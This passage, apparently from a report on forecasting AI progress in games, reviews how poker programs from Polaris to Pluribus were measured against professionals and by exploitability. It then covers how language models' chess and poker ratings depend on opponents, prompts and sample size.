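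These results still contain a lot of luck. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reanalysed both matches with a method that requires knowing exactly how Polaris chose its moves. For each hand, he considered every pair of private cards with which Polaris could have made the same bets, and weighted the results by how likely it was to make those bets with each pair. Combined with an older correction for luck, this method reduced the standard deviation per hand from about 1,800 mbb/g, with swapped seats alone, to about 650.

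The averages below come from his figures for each session, with 95 percent margins of error. The adjusted figure for 2008 leaves out one session, because the team lost the record of which strategies Polaris had used.

| | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won, drawn and lost by Polaris | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Polaris's actual winnings, mbb/g | −10 ± 78 | 33 ± 67 |
| Winnings adjusted for luck, mbb/g | 52 ± 27 | 61 ± 27 |

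The adjusted figures suggest that Polaris was already ahead of the professionals in 2007, by about the same margin as in 2008, although the official results make it look as if it overtook them between the two matches. Polaris may still have improved, because its opponents in 2008 may have been stronger. But a forecaster who used 2008 as the date when programs passed professionals would have been using a date that depended partly on luck.

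### Calculating exploitability for full-size programs

Nobody knew how exploitable Polaris was when it played these matches. The obvious way to find a best response is to examine every state of the game, and limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 of them. At three billion states a second, that would take ten years.

Johanson and colleagues cut the time for this calculation to about a day in 2011. Their program steps through only the shared cards and the bets, which a spectator could see, and evaluates all possible private hands together at each step. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting private hands by strength avoided comparing every pair and made the evaluation at the end of a hand 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as identical shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. They also split the work into 24,570 independent pieces so that 72 processors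 could share it.

They then tested programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Program | Exploitability, mbb/g | Result against Rockhopper, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, main entry | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean, second entry | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper won the competition's knockout-style event, although its exploitability was more than twice Hyperborean's. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table, won the event for the largest total winnings. Its designers had accepted more exploitability to win more from weak opponents.

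Even Hyperborean would have lost 135 mbb/g to its best response, nearly three times what a professional hopes to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without knowing Hyperborean's whole strategy in advance.

Their results also showed that as CFR ran longer, its strategy kept getting closer to perfect in the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Someone who measured progress only in the simplified game would have seen steady improvement even after the program started getting easier to beat.

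### An essentially perfect strategy

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, January 2015) presented a program called Cepheus, whose strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Michael Bowling, who led the project, also made the forecast of 2020 at the latest for Go.

The method brings exploitability ever closer to zero without reaching it, so the researchers needed a threshold for calling the game solved. They imagined someone who knows the best response to Cepheus and plays it without error for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the standard error of the average result is 5,000/√61,000,000, or 0.64 mbb/g. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95 percent confidence, gives about 1.05. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, the player therefore couldn't reliably distinguish an exploitability below 1 mbb/g from zero.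 Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved for this reason.

They used CFR+, a new version of CFR by Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland. It resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that has done badly can be chosen again as soon as it becomes useful. In ordinary CFR, the action might first have to make up a large negative total. CFR+ also covers the whole game in every iteration instead of a sample, and the researchers found that they could use the latest strategy without averaging it with earlier ones. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proves a mathematical bound that may partly explain why CFR+ works so well, but Johanson wrote in 2016 that there was still only intuition for its speed.

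Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes of storage. Tammelin's compression reduced this to 11 terabytes, which the team spread over the disks of 200 machines with 4,800 processor cores. The calculation took 68.5 days to complete 1,579 rounds.

### Whether the trend would have dated the solution

In 1997 the specialists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". Exploitability figures would have given a forecaster in 2011 a better basis for prediction. The table uses figures from Bowling and colleagues, who later also had the older programs play against Cepheus.

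| Year | Program | Exploitability, mbb/g | Average loss to Cepheus, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Polaris | 276 | 26 |
| 2008 | Polaris | 235 | 22 |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 441 | 19 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 | 11 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106 | 8 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR | 37 | 9 |
| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Exploitability fell from 276 mbb/g in 2007 to 106 in 2011, leaving aside the bad year in between. A straight line through those two figures falls by 42 a year and reaches 1 mbb/g in 2013. But the line soon goes below zero, and exploitability can't be negative, so a forecaster might well have assumed a constant percentage decline, which would be 21 percent a year and reach 1 mbb/g in 2030.

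The team finished the calculation in 2014, so the less plausible curve gave the better date. A true zero fixes where progress has to end but not how quickly programs approach it, so the forecaster still has to choose a curve. Here, that choice changes the forecast by 17 years.

The size of solvable games was a better guide. It grew about 3.4-fold a year, from 3.9 million decision points in 2005 to 5.8 billion in 2011, when Johanson's group solved a simplified game of that size for the competition that year. The full game was about 2,400 times larger, so reaching it at that rate would have taken another 6.4 years.

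| Trend | Latest data used | Forecast for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability, straight line | 2011 | 2013 |
| Exploitability, constant percentage | 2011 | 2030 |
| Size of solvable games, constant percentage | 2011 | 2017 |
| Size of solvable games, constant percentage | 2012 | 2016 |

The forecasts from game size were only two or three years late. Their rationale was also clearer, since a program that can solve a game with 13.8 trillion decision points can solve limit hold'em without simplifying it.

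In 2012 the researchers had reason to be less optimistic. They had developed CFR-BR, a method that looks for the least exploitable strategy within a simplified game. When they ran it on a much larger simplified game, using two terabytes of memory, the strategy's exploitability levelled off at about 26 mbb/g. Johanson writes that, judging by the trend, they would reach 1 mbb/g only when the simplified game was as large as the real one. Neil Burch then found a way to solve the full game with far less memory, but it needed too much computation.

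A forecaster who looked only at the best method of 2012 would have seen it stall, much as Go programs had stalled at 6 dan. CFR+ and better compression brought further progress within two years, on a cluster that a university group could use. Exploitability had fallen from 276 to 37 mbb/g between 2007 and 2012, or about 33 percent a year. At that rate, the further fall to 0.986 would have taken nine years, but it took two, a discontinuity of seven years. A straight line through the same two figures would have predicted the fall in less than one year, which makes the actual result over a year late.

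### Strong results far from perfect play

Polaris beat professionals in 2008 with strategies that were exploitable for 227 to 264 mbb/g. Yet it lost only 22 mbb/g to Cepheus, less than half of what a professional hopes to win, and Cepheus would finish ahead in only about 54 percent of 500-hand matches between them. Cepheus plays the same near-perfect strategy against everyone and doesn't target a particular opponent's weaknesses. A best response, the strategy that wins the most against a given opponent, could have won about ten times as much from Polaris.

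Polaris therefore already did almost as well as possible against a perfect player, but was still far from perfect itself. Results against a perfect player and exploitability can even move in opposite directions. Hyperborean's loss to Cepheus fell from 22.5 mbb/g in 2008 to 18.9 in 2009, while its exploitability rose from 267 to 441. The team had solved a more detailed version of the game in separate pieces, which improved the program's ordinary play but left larger weaknesses for an opponent who knew how to exploit them.

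Exploitability also couldn't have predicted when programs would overtake professionals, because nobody can measure it for a person. The calculation requires the probability of every action at every decision point, which no player could write down. The best substitute is people's results against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues put it online and divided the 821 most active usernames into five groups by skill. To keep luck from inflating the top group's results, they ranked players on half of their hands and measured them on the other half. The best fifth lost 87 mbb/g, more than any of the older programs had. These players were website visitors, though, and probably weaker than the professionals who played Polaris.

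Go programs can also be far stronger than people and still have a very high exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 973 of 1,000 games, even when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's exploitability is therefore about 0.95 or more, where 1 is the worst possible. The attacking program plays a strange and generally weak game, but it gets KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained new attackers, one of which won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence,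 and a different type of neural network, but new attackers beat those programs too. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents does not reveal this weakness, because those opponents rarely build the positions that expose it.

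## No-limit poker from Claudico to Pluribus

In no-limit poker, a player can bet any number of chips up to all they have. This gives the two-player game about 10^161 decision points, compared with roughly 10^13 in limit poker. In May 2015, four months after Cepheus essentially solved the limit game, the no-limit program Claudico lost to four professionals. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from the same laboratory, beat four professionals by a larger margin than Claudico had lost by.

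### Two matches twenty months apart

Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University built both Claudico and Libratus. Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all among the top ten specialists in the two-player game. Libratus played 30,000 hands against each of Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. As in the Polaris matches, the professionals played in pairs with mirrored cards to reduce the effect of luck.

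Claudico finished 732,713 chips behind, a loss of 92 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a big blind was 100 chips. Ganzfried, who helped write Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that the loss was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was about 50 mbb/g. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, or 147 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g.

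| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Program's result, mbb/g, with 95 percent margin | −92 ± 100 | 147 ± 80 |

The swing is 239 mbb/g, almost five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. Its margin of error is about 125 mbb/g, so the true swing could be from about 115 to 365 mbb/g.

Some of the swing from Claudico to Libratus may come from the change of opponents. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) gives the individual results against Claudico. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk won 213,671, Kim won 70,491 and Les lost 80,482. Kim and Les, the two who returned in 2017, together finished almost level with Claudico. If Libratus also won 147 mbb/g from these two, the swing against them was only about 145 mbb/g. But Kim's partner in 2015 was Li and Les's was Polk, so Kim and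 Les may have had the worse side of the mirrored cards.

The format also changed slightly. In 2017 the professionals played two hands at once, which may have hurt their play, and they had more days to study the program together.

Claudico's loss was within the range of gaps between professionals. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands, in which Kim beat another specialist by 139 mbb/g and Polk beat another by 247. But matches that short have a margin of error of more than 200 mbb/g.

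Nobody can say how many years of earlier progress this jump equals, because Claudico's match was the first of its kind and there was no earlier rate of progress to use.

### How many hands a result needs

The number of hands needed to distinguish an edge from chance is roughly

hands = (1.64 × standard deviation per hand / edge)².

No-limit results vary far more than limit results because a player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand between two copies of a no-limit program, compared with about 5 in limit poker. Detecting an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand (50 mbb/g) therefore takes about 181,000 hands, almost seven times as many as in limit. At the pace of the Libratus match, four professionals would need a month to play that many hands.

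Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, reduces this noise. It needs the program's complete strategy and a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth. For each card dealt and each random choice the program made, it compares the estimated value afterwards with the average over everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the result. If a card raises the program's estimated winnings from 0.5 to 2.5 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts 2 big blinds. It also averages over the program's possible private cards, as Johanson did for Polaris. The corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either side, but poor estimates remove less of the noise.

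In the same test, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to 4 big blinds, which means about a tenth as many hands.

| Edge, mbb/g | Hands needed, counting chips | Hands needed, with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1 million | 310,000 |
| 50 | 181,000 | 18,000 |
| 92 (Claudico's loss) | 54,000 | 5,200 |
| 147 (Libratus's win) | 21,000 | 2,000 |

In a match of the listed length, a real edge of that size would still go undetected about half of the time. Detecting it nine times in ten takes roughly three times as many hands.

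If AIVAT had existed in 2015 and worked equally well on Claudico's match, the standard error would have been about 15 instead of 50. A loss of 92 would then have been conclusive, and forecasters would have known fairly precisely how far behind the program was. Instead, the university announced a "statistical tie". *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the result as on the very edge of the statistical test. Researchers are still improving the method, most recently in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), which cites the 20-day Libratus match as an example of how expensive such tests are.

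### From rounding bets to solving subgames

Like the older limit programs, Claudico followed a strategy for a simplified game, which its authors had spent several months computing. This simplified game also left out most bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount that was missing from the simplified game, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, A and B. It chose A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

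where x is the actual bet and all three are fractions of the pot. A bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes are 0 and 0.25, Claudico reads the bet as no bet at all one time in six.

These errors accumulate during a hand. In one hand, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It folded with a 33 percent chance of winning against the opponent's actual cards, although it needed only about 25 percent to justify continuing. Polk considered this problem Claudico's biggest weakness.

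Claudico avoided the problem only in the last betting round, where it used the true pot size and computed a new strategy during play. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game.

Libratus did this from the third betting round onwards, and again whenever the opponent chose an unexpected bet size. The best strategy for the rest of a hand depends on how each player would have acted in other situations, so Libratus solved a slightly altered version of the remaining game, called a subgame. In this version, the opponent receives random private cards and can either play on or take the estimated value of those cards under Libratus's precomputed "blueprint" strategy. The new strategy must therefore give the opponent little reason to play on, whatever cards they hold.

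Brown and Sandholm tested this in small poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Solving the last round without the safeguard cut exploitability from 91 to 6 mbb/g in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. With the safeguard, exploitability fell by at least three quarters in all three games. In a separate test with unexpected bet sizes, rounding the bets left a program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, while solving a new subgame each time reduced this to 119.

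Libratus also used more computation than Claudico. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gives two to three million hours of computation for Claudico and around 15 million core hours (one processor core running for an hour) for Libratus. But the extra computation in the blueprint doesn't seem to explain Libratus's strength against other programs. Libratus lost to the group's previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 ± 15 mbb/g when it used only its blueprint, but won by 63 ± 28 mbb/g with subgame solving.

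The third change was that Libratus repaired its strategy between sessions. Each night it picked three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in its blueprint. It computed responses to them on the supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm explains that this fixed holes in the program's own strategy, whereas earlier researchers had usually tried to exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

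We can't tell from the match score how much the repairs helped. Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, report that Libratus led by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, or 93 mbb/g. It therefore won about 185 mbb/g over the remaining hands. The increase of about 92 mbb/g is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 160.

Claudico's match had an even larger change halfway through. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, so Claudico lost 149 mbb/g up to then and 28 mbb/g afterwards. The four partial results, in order, are −149, −28, 93 and 185 mbb/g. They look like steady progress, but the changes within each match could easily be luck.

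### DeepStack

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, beat professionals at this game before Libratus did. Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. It won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips, or 486 ± 40 after AIVAT's corrections (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*).

DeepStack solves a new subgame at every decision instead of using a blueprint. It looks only a limited distance ahead, as a chess program does. Beyond that distance, a neural network estimates how much each possible private hand is worth to each player. The main network learned from ten million randomly generated poker situations that the researchers had already solved. To solve each subgame, DeepStack tracks how likely it would be to hold each pair of cards, given its own bets so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each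 pair.

DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's, but its opponents were probably much weaker. They were professionals but not specialists in two-player no-limit poker, and only the top three finishers earned a prize. Of the eleven who completed the planned 3,000 hands, two lost over 1,000 mbb/g, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The best of the eleven lost an estimated 70 ± 119. Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, lost 212 ± 143.

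The same data show how misleading unadjusted results can be. The player who lost an estimated 70 mbb/g had actually won 515 in chips.

### What competitions between programs could show

The most regular evidence about no-limit programs came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where they played one another. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2016) reports that Sandholm's group won the two-player no-limit events in 2014 and 2016. There was no competition in 2015. In 2016 the group's program, Baby Tartanian8, beat second-placed Slumbot by only 12 ± 10 mbb/g.

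These results rank the programs but don't show how they compare with people. Each program's winnings in the competition come from other programs' losses, so the table would look the same whether the entrants were all far weaker or all far stronger than the professionals. Ganzfried writes that Claudico's team had "no idea what to expect", because all its earlier tests had been against other programs.

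The margins can't be added to results against people either. Libratus beat the professionals by 147 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8 by 63. If margins added up, Baby Tartanian8 would have beaten the professionals by 84 and Slumbot by 72, and competition programs would already have been well ahead of the best people in 2016 without anyone noticing. More likely, people do better against such programs than another program would, because people look for weaknesses and change their play to exploit them.

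Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, looked for those weaknesses directly. No-limit poker is too large for an exact calculation of exploitability, so they built an opponent called local best response. It has access to the program's whole strategy and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it considers every possible pair of private cards equally likely for the program.
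2. After each action by the program, it updates those probabilities according to how often the program would act that way with each pair.
3. It estimates the value of each action it could take, assuming that neither side bets again unless the program folds at once.
4. It chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and local best response would win 20 percent of the time if it checked (did not bet). Checking is then worth 2 big blinds. Suppose also that the program would fold 60 percent of its hands to a bet of 10 big blinds, and that local best response would beat the remaining hands 10 percent of the time. Betting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2 big blinds, so local best response bluffs.

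Local best response is a legal way to play, so its average winnings can't exceed the program's true exploitability. The table gives its best results against each program.

| Program | 2016 competition | Exploitability, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | First | Not tested |
| Slumbot | Second | At least about 4,000 |
| Act1 | Third | At least about 3,300 |
| A player who always folds | | 750 |

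Both tested entrants would have lost far less to their worst opponent by folding every hand. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Grouping similar cards caused much of the programs' weakness, but a program that distinguished every hand and modeled only a few bet sizes still lost 2,403 mbb/g when local best response could use other sizes.

These figures might have led a forecaster in December 2016 to overestimate how badly professionals would beat any program. Claudico had used the same general approach and lost only 92 mbb/g to professionals who couldn't see its full strategy. The test did show that the standard approach was far from perfect. Lisý and Bowling concluded that closely approximating an equilibrium would require a substantial change of method, which DeepStack had already made. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb/g to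 DeepStack under every setting tried. This doesn't prove that DeepStack was hard to exploit, because local best response can miss weaknesses. For example, it lost 536 mbb/g to the program that distinguished every hand when it used only that program's bet sizes, even though a full best response with the same sizes would have won 90 mbb/g.

### Forecasts before the 2017 match

The growth in the size of solvable games had been a fairly good guide to when limit poker would be solved, but it was no help with no-limit poker. If that size kept growing 3.4-fold a year from limit poker in 2014, it would reach no-limit poker's 10^161 decision points in about 2290. But that is a forecast for solving the game, and a program can beat professionals sooner. Polaris beat professionals at limit poker six years before Cepheus solved it.

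Claudico's match showed forecasters how well the program played, but not how fast such programs were improving. The best evidence of that pace came from Les, who had watched the group's 2014 program play before he faced Claudico. He called the advances in eight months "huge", and Spice and Watts wrote that this pace suggested the program might need only another year to be clearly better than the professionals. Sandholm also expected programs to overtake them soon. These forecasts were a little early but close. However, the group scrapped Claudico completely after the match and started again, according to Communications of the ACM, so the progress didn't come from improving a single program.

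Forecasters could also have looked at the methods. In October 2015, Ganzfried called better computation during play in the rounds before the last a promising research direction. Polk's praise for Claudico's last-round play was a reason to think this would help. As with neural networks in Go, such evidence suggested where a jump might come from, but not when.

Bookmakers were much less optimistic than Les or Sandholm. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, reports that international betting sites had odds between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus as the match began, and Darrow (2017) gives the same range. These odds imply that Libratus had a 17 to 20 percent chance of winning, or less after allowing for the bookmakers' profit.

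The odds suggest that bookmakers expected an average improvement of less than 40 mbb/g in twenty months. This estimate assumes that Claudico's true level was 92 mbb/g below the professionals, with a standard error of 50, and that the new match had a standard error of 40. A 20 percent chance of winning then corresponds to an expected loss of about 55 mbb/g. The measured swing was 239 mbb/g, and even the low end of its range, 115, is about three times the improvement the bookmakers expected.

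Les, who had been impressed by Claudico's progress, said before the rematch that he didn't know what to expect. Chou admitted during the match that the professionals had underestimated Libratus at first.

### Pluribus and the cost of computing

In June 2019 Sandholm and Noam Brown, who had built Libratus together, tested Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. An equilibrium strategy can lose on average when there are more than two players, so a program's distance from an equilibrium no longer shows how safe its strategy is. Results against people therefore became the main test.

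Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself, then searched for a better one during play. The search stopped a few moves ahead, where each player could continue with the blueprint or with one of three variants that favor folding, calling or raising, respectively. A strategy that is too predictable does badly in this search because another player can switch to the continuation that exploits it.

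Brown and Sandholm (2019) report two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In one, Pluribus played five professionals and won 48 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), with a standard error of 25 after AIVAT's corrections for luck. In the other, five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time and won by an average of 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15.

The first result is 1.9 standard errors from zero. It passes the one-sided test at the 95 percent level that Brown and Sandholm used, but would narrowly fail a two-sided one. Claudico's loss was about as far from zero in the other direction, and its makers called that a tie. The second experiment's consistent result strengthens the case that Pluribus was better than the professionals.

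Pluribus's margin is not directly comparable with the two-player results, because the forced bets come round less often at a six-player table. A player who always folds loses 250 mbb/g there, compared with 750 in a two-player game. Pluribus's 48 and Libratus's 147 are both about a fifth of what that player would lose in the same game.

Pluribus needed far less computing power than the earlier programs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives the core hours for Pluribus and Libratus. The last column calculates the cost of all four programs from their core hours, using the rate implied by Brown and Sandholm's figure of $144 for Pluribus at 2019 cloud prices.

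| Program | Core hours before the match | Hardware during play | Cost at Pluribus's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2 to 3 million | | $23,000 to $35,000 |
| DeepStack | about 1.5 million, plus half a year on one graphics processor | One graphics card | about $18,000, without graphics processors |
| Libratus | 15 million | 1,400 cores | about $174,000 |
| Pluribus | 12,400 | 28 cores | $144 |

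The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* reports that Libratus's computation took two months and Pluribus's took eight days. Much of the reduction came from limiting how far ahead Pluribus searched, whereas Libratus always solved its subgames to the end of the hand.

A forecast based on computing power would have badly underestimated Pluribus. From Claudico to Libratus, computing power rose five- to sevenfold and results improved by 239 mbb/g, or about 270 to 340 mbb/g for each tenfold increase in computing power. Pluribus used about 1,200 times less computation than Libratus. At that rate, a program with so little computation would lose 700 to 900 mbb/g in the two-player game, about as much as a player who folds every hand. This isn't a strict test because Pluribus played six-player poker, but that game is larger and should have needed more computation.

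The error comes from crediting the whole improvement to hardware when much of it came from solving subgames during play. Pluribus ran on two processors of a type Intel had sold since 2014, and its blueprint took less than 1 percent of the computation used for Claudico's. The machines needed to run Pluribus therefore already existed when Claudico lost.

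## Language models that play chess and poker

AlphaGo could play only Go, and Libratus could play only poker. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text. They were not designed to play games, but they can attempt any game described to them. Researchers now have them play chess and poker and publish their Elo ratings or winnings, which gives forecasters new scores to extrapolate.

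### Chess benchmarks

In the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model first has to beat an opponent that picks legal moves at random. More than 50 models each played 30 games against it, always as Black. On its turn, a model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it doesn't see the earlier moves. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or hasn't moved after ten exchanges. Games that reach 100 moves by each side are draws.

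Most models couldn't reliably beat the random player. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, won 45 percent of their games on average, while other models won 0.7 percent. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at its medium reasoning setting.

The better models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels that roughly match ratings on the website chess.com. o3, at its low setting, played 30 games against each of six levels and earned a rating of 758, slightly above the site's average. Several other models played only the lowest level. A rating based on 30 games against an equal opponent has a margin of error of about ±124 points, and the margin is larger if the opponent is much weaker or stronger.

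The rating also depends on how the prompt presents the game. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low setting, scored 73 percent against the random player under the normal rules. The same model scored 97 percent when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. Under the Elo formula, that increase equals about 410 points.

In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early OpenAI model, the moves so far in standard chess notation and had it continue the text. He estimated its rating at about 1,740, nearly 1,000 points above the later figure for o3. The two ratings come from different rating pools, but the prompt format probably explains most of the gap. A forecaster who plotted both on one chart would conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse at chess.

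Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle launched in August 2025, has language models play one another. Eight models played in the first event. They received only text, with no tools or list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout with up to four games per match, won by o3, which beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

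A knockout that short is a poor measure of strength, so the organisers based their leaderboard on separate games between every pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred games per pair, while Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying there were more than 40. If two models are equally strong and never draw, 40 games measure the gap between them to within about 110 Elo points, and 100 games to within about 70.

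Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings by February 2026, with a significant increase over the Gemini 2.5 generation. The ratings come only from games between language models, so they don't show how Gemini 3 would do against a person.

*ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested thirteen language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated about 1100 on the chess website Lichess, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

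These tests cover only models released in early 2026 or before, so they don't show how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or other leading models of late 2026 play chess. Progress since the tests has been too fast to assume that the old ratings still hold.

### One network, two ratings

A rating can be misleading even after many games if the opponents are unusual. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The training data contained about 15 billion examples from 10 million games. The network played the move with the best predicted result, without looking ahead.

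The same network, playing the same way, earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people and 2,299 against other programs. A player rated 596 points above another should score 97 percent against them. Chess engines on the Swedish list took about 11 years to improve by that much.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, but most programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a game it was winning. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Finally, people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two rating pools are only loosely connected.

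The title calls the network "grandmaster-level", which fairly describes the first rating but not the second. Anyone adding the network to a chart of chess progress would need to know which opponents the chart's other ratings are based on.

A rating can also reflect a different part of a program than its description suggests. Queen, which three Princeton researchers released in October 2026, is a language model that explains its moves in words and has a rating of 2,697. It contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that this network alone is rated 2,987. Without that network, the language model lost all 32 of its games, so its rating of 514 mainly shows that it is very weak.

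### Poker tournaments

Language models have also played a lot of no-limit poker, mostly against one another. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day event with nine chatbots. Each started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. *AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, lists profits of $36,691 for o3 and $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came second. Luck could easily produce that $3,050 difference over so few hands, unless the big blind was only a dollar or so.

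Other tests used more hands. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models each played 1,000 hands against every other model. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* tested 17 models over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. *Poker Arena*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Game Arena added two-player no-limit poker in February 2026, with a tournament and a leaderboard.

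The next table estimates how much luck could affect each model's average result. It uses the standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand from the earlier test of AIVAT. That test used a two-player game, so the estimates are rough for games with more than two players.

| Test | Hands per model | 95 percent margin, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-chatbot event | 3,799 | 410 |
| Ohanian | 5,000 | 360 |
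| Vals AI | about 11,800, if seats were shared equally | 230 |
| *Poker Arena* | up to 50,000 | 110 |

These tests can detect very bad play, but none could reliably detect the 50 mbb/g that a strong professional hopes to win. In Ohanian's matches, GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 1,430 mbb/g. That is almost ten times Libratus's margin over professionals and nearly twice the 750 mbb/g that GPT-5.2's opponents would have lost by folding every hand. The players went broke and bought new chips 368 times, so the swings were probably larger than the table assumes, but GPT-5.2 was clearly far better than its opponents.

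GPT-5.2's opponents were other language models, and a moderately good player can win enormous amounts from reckless ones. As in the old competitions between poker programs, the winnings measure only how the models compare with one another, so they don't establish that GPT-5.2 plays better than Libratus.

*Poker Arena* also criticises benchmarks that reduce play to a single score. It adds a profile of nine skills, such as choosing bet sizes and using position at the table. The profile could show which skills a model is improving before it starts to win, but a forecaster would have to decide how much each skill matters.

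### One illegal move

Chess engines play only legal moves because their programmers build in the rules. A language model writes its move as text, so it can try to move a piece that it lost ten moves ago. If one illegal move loses the game, the model loses however good its other moves were.

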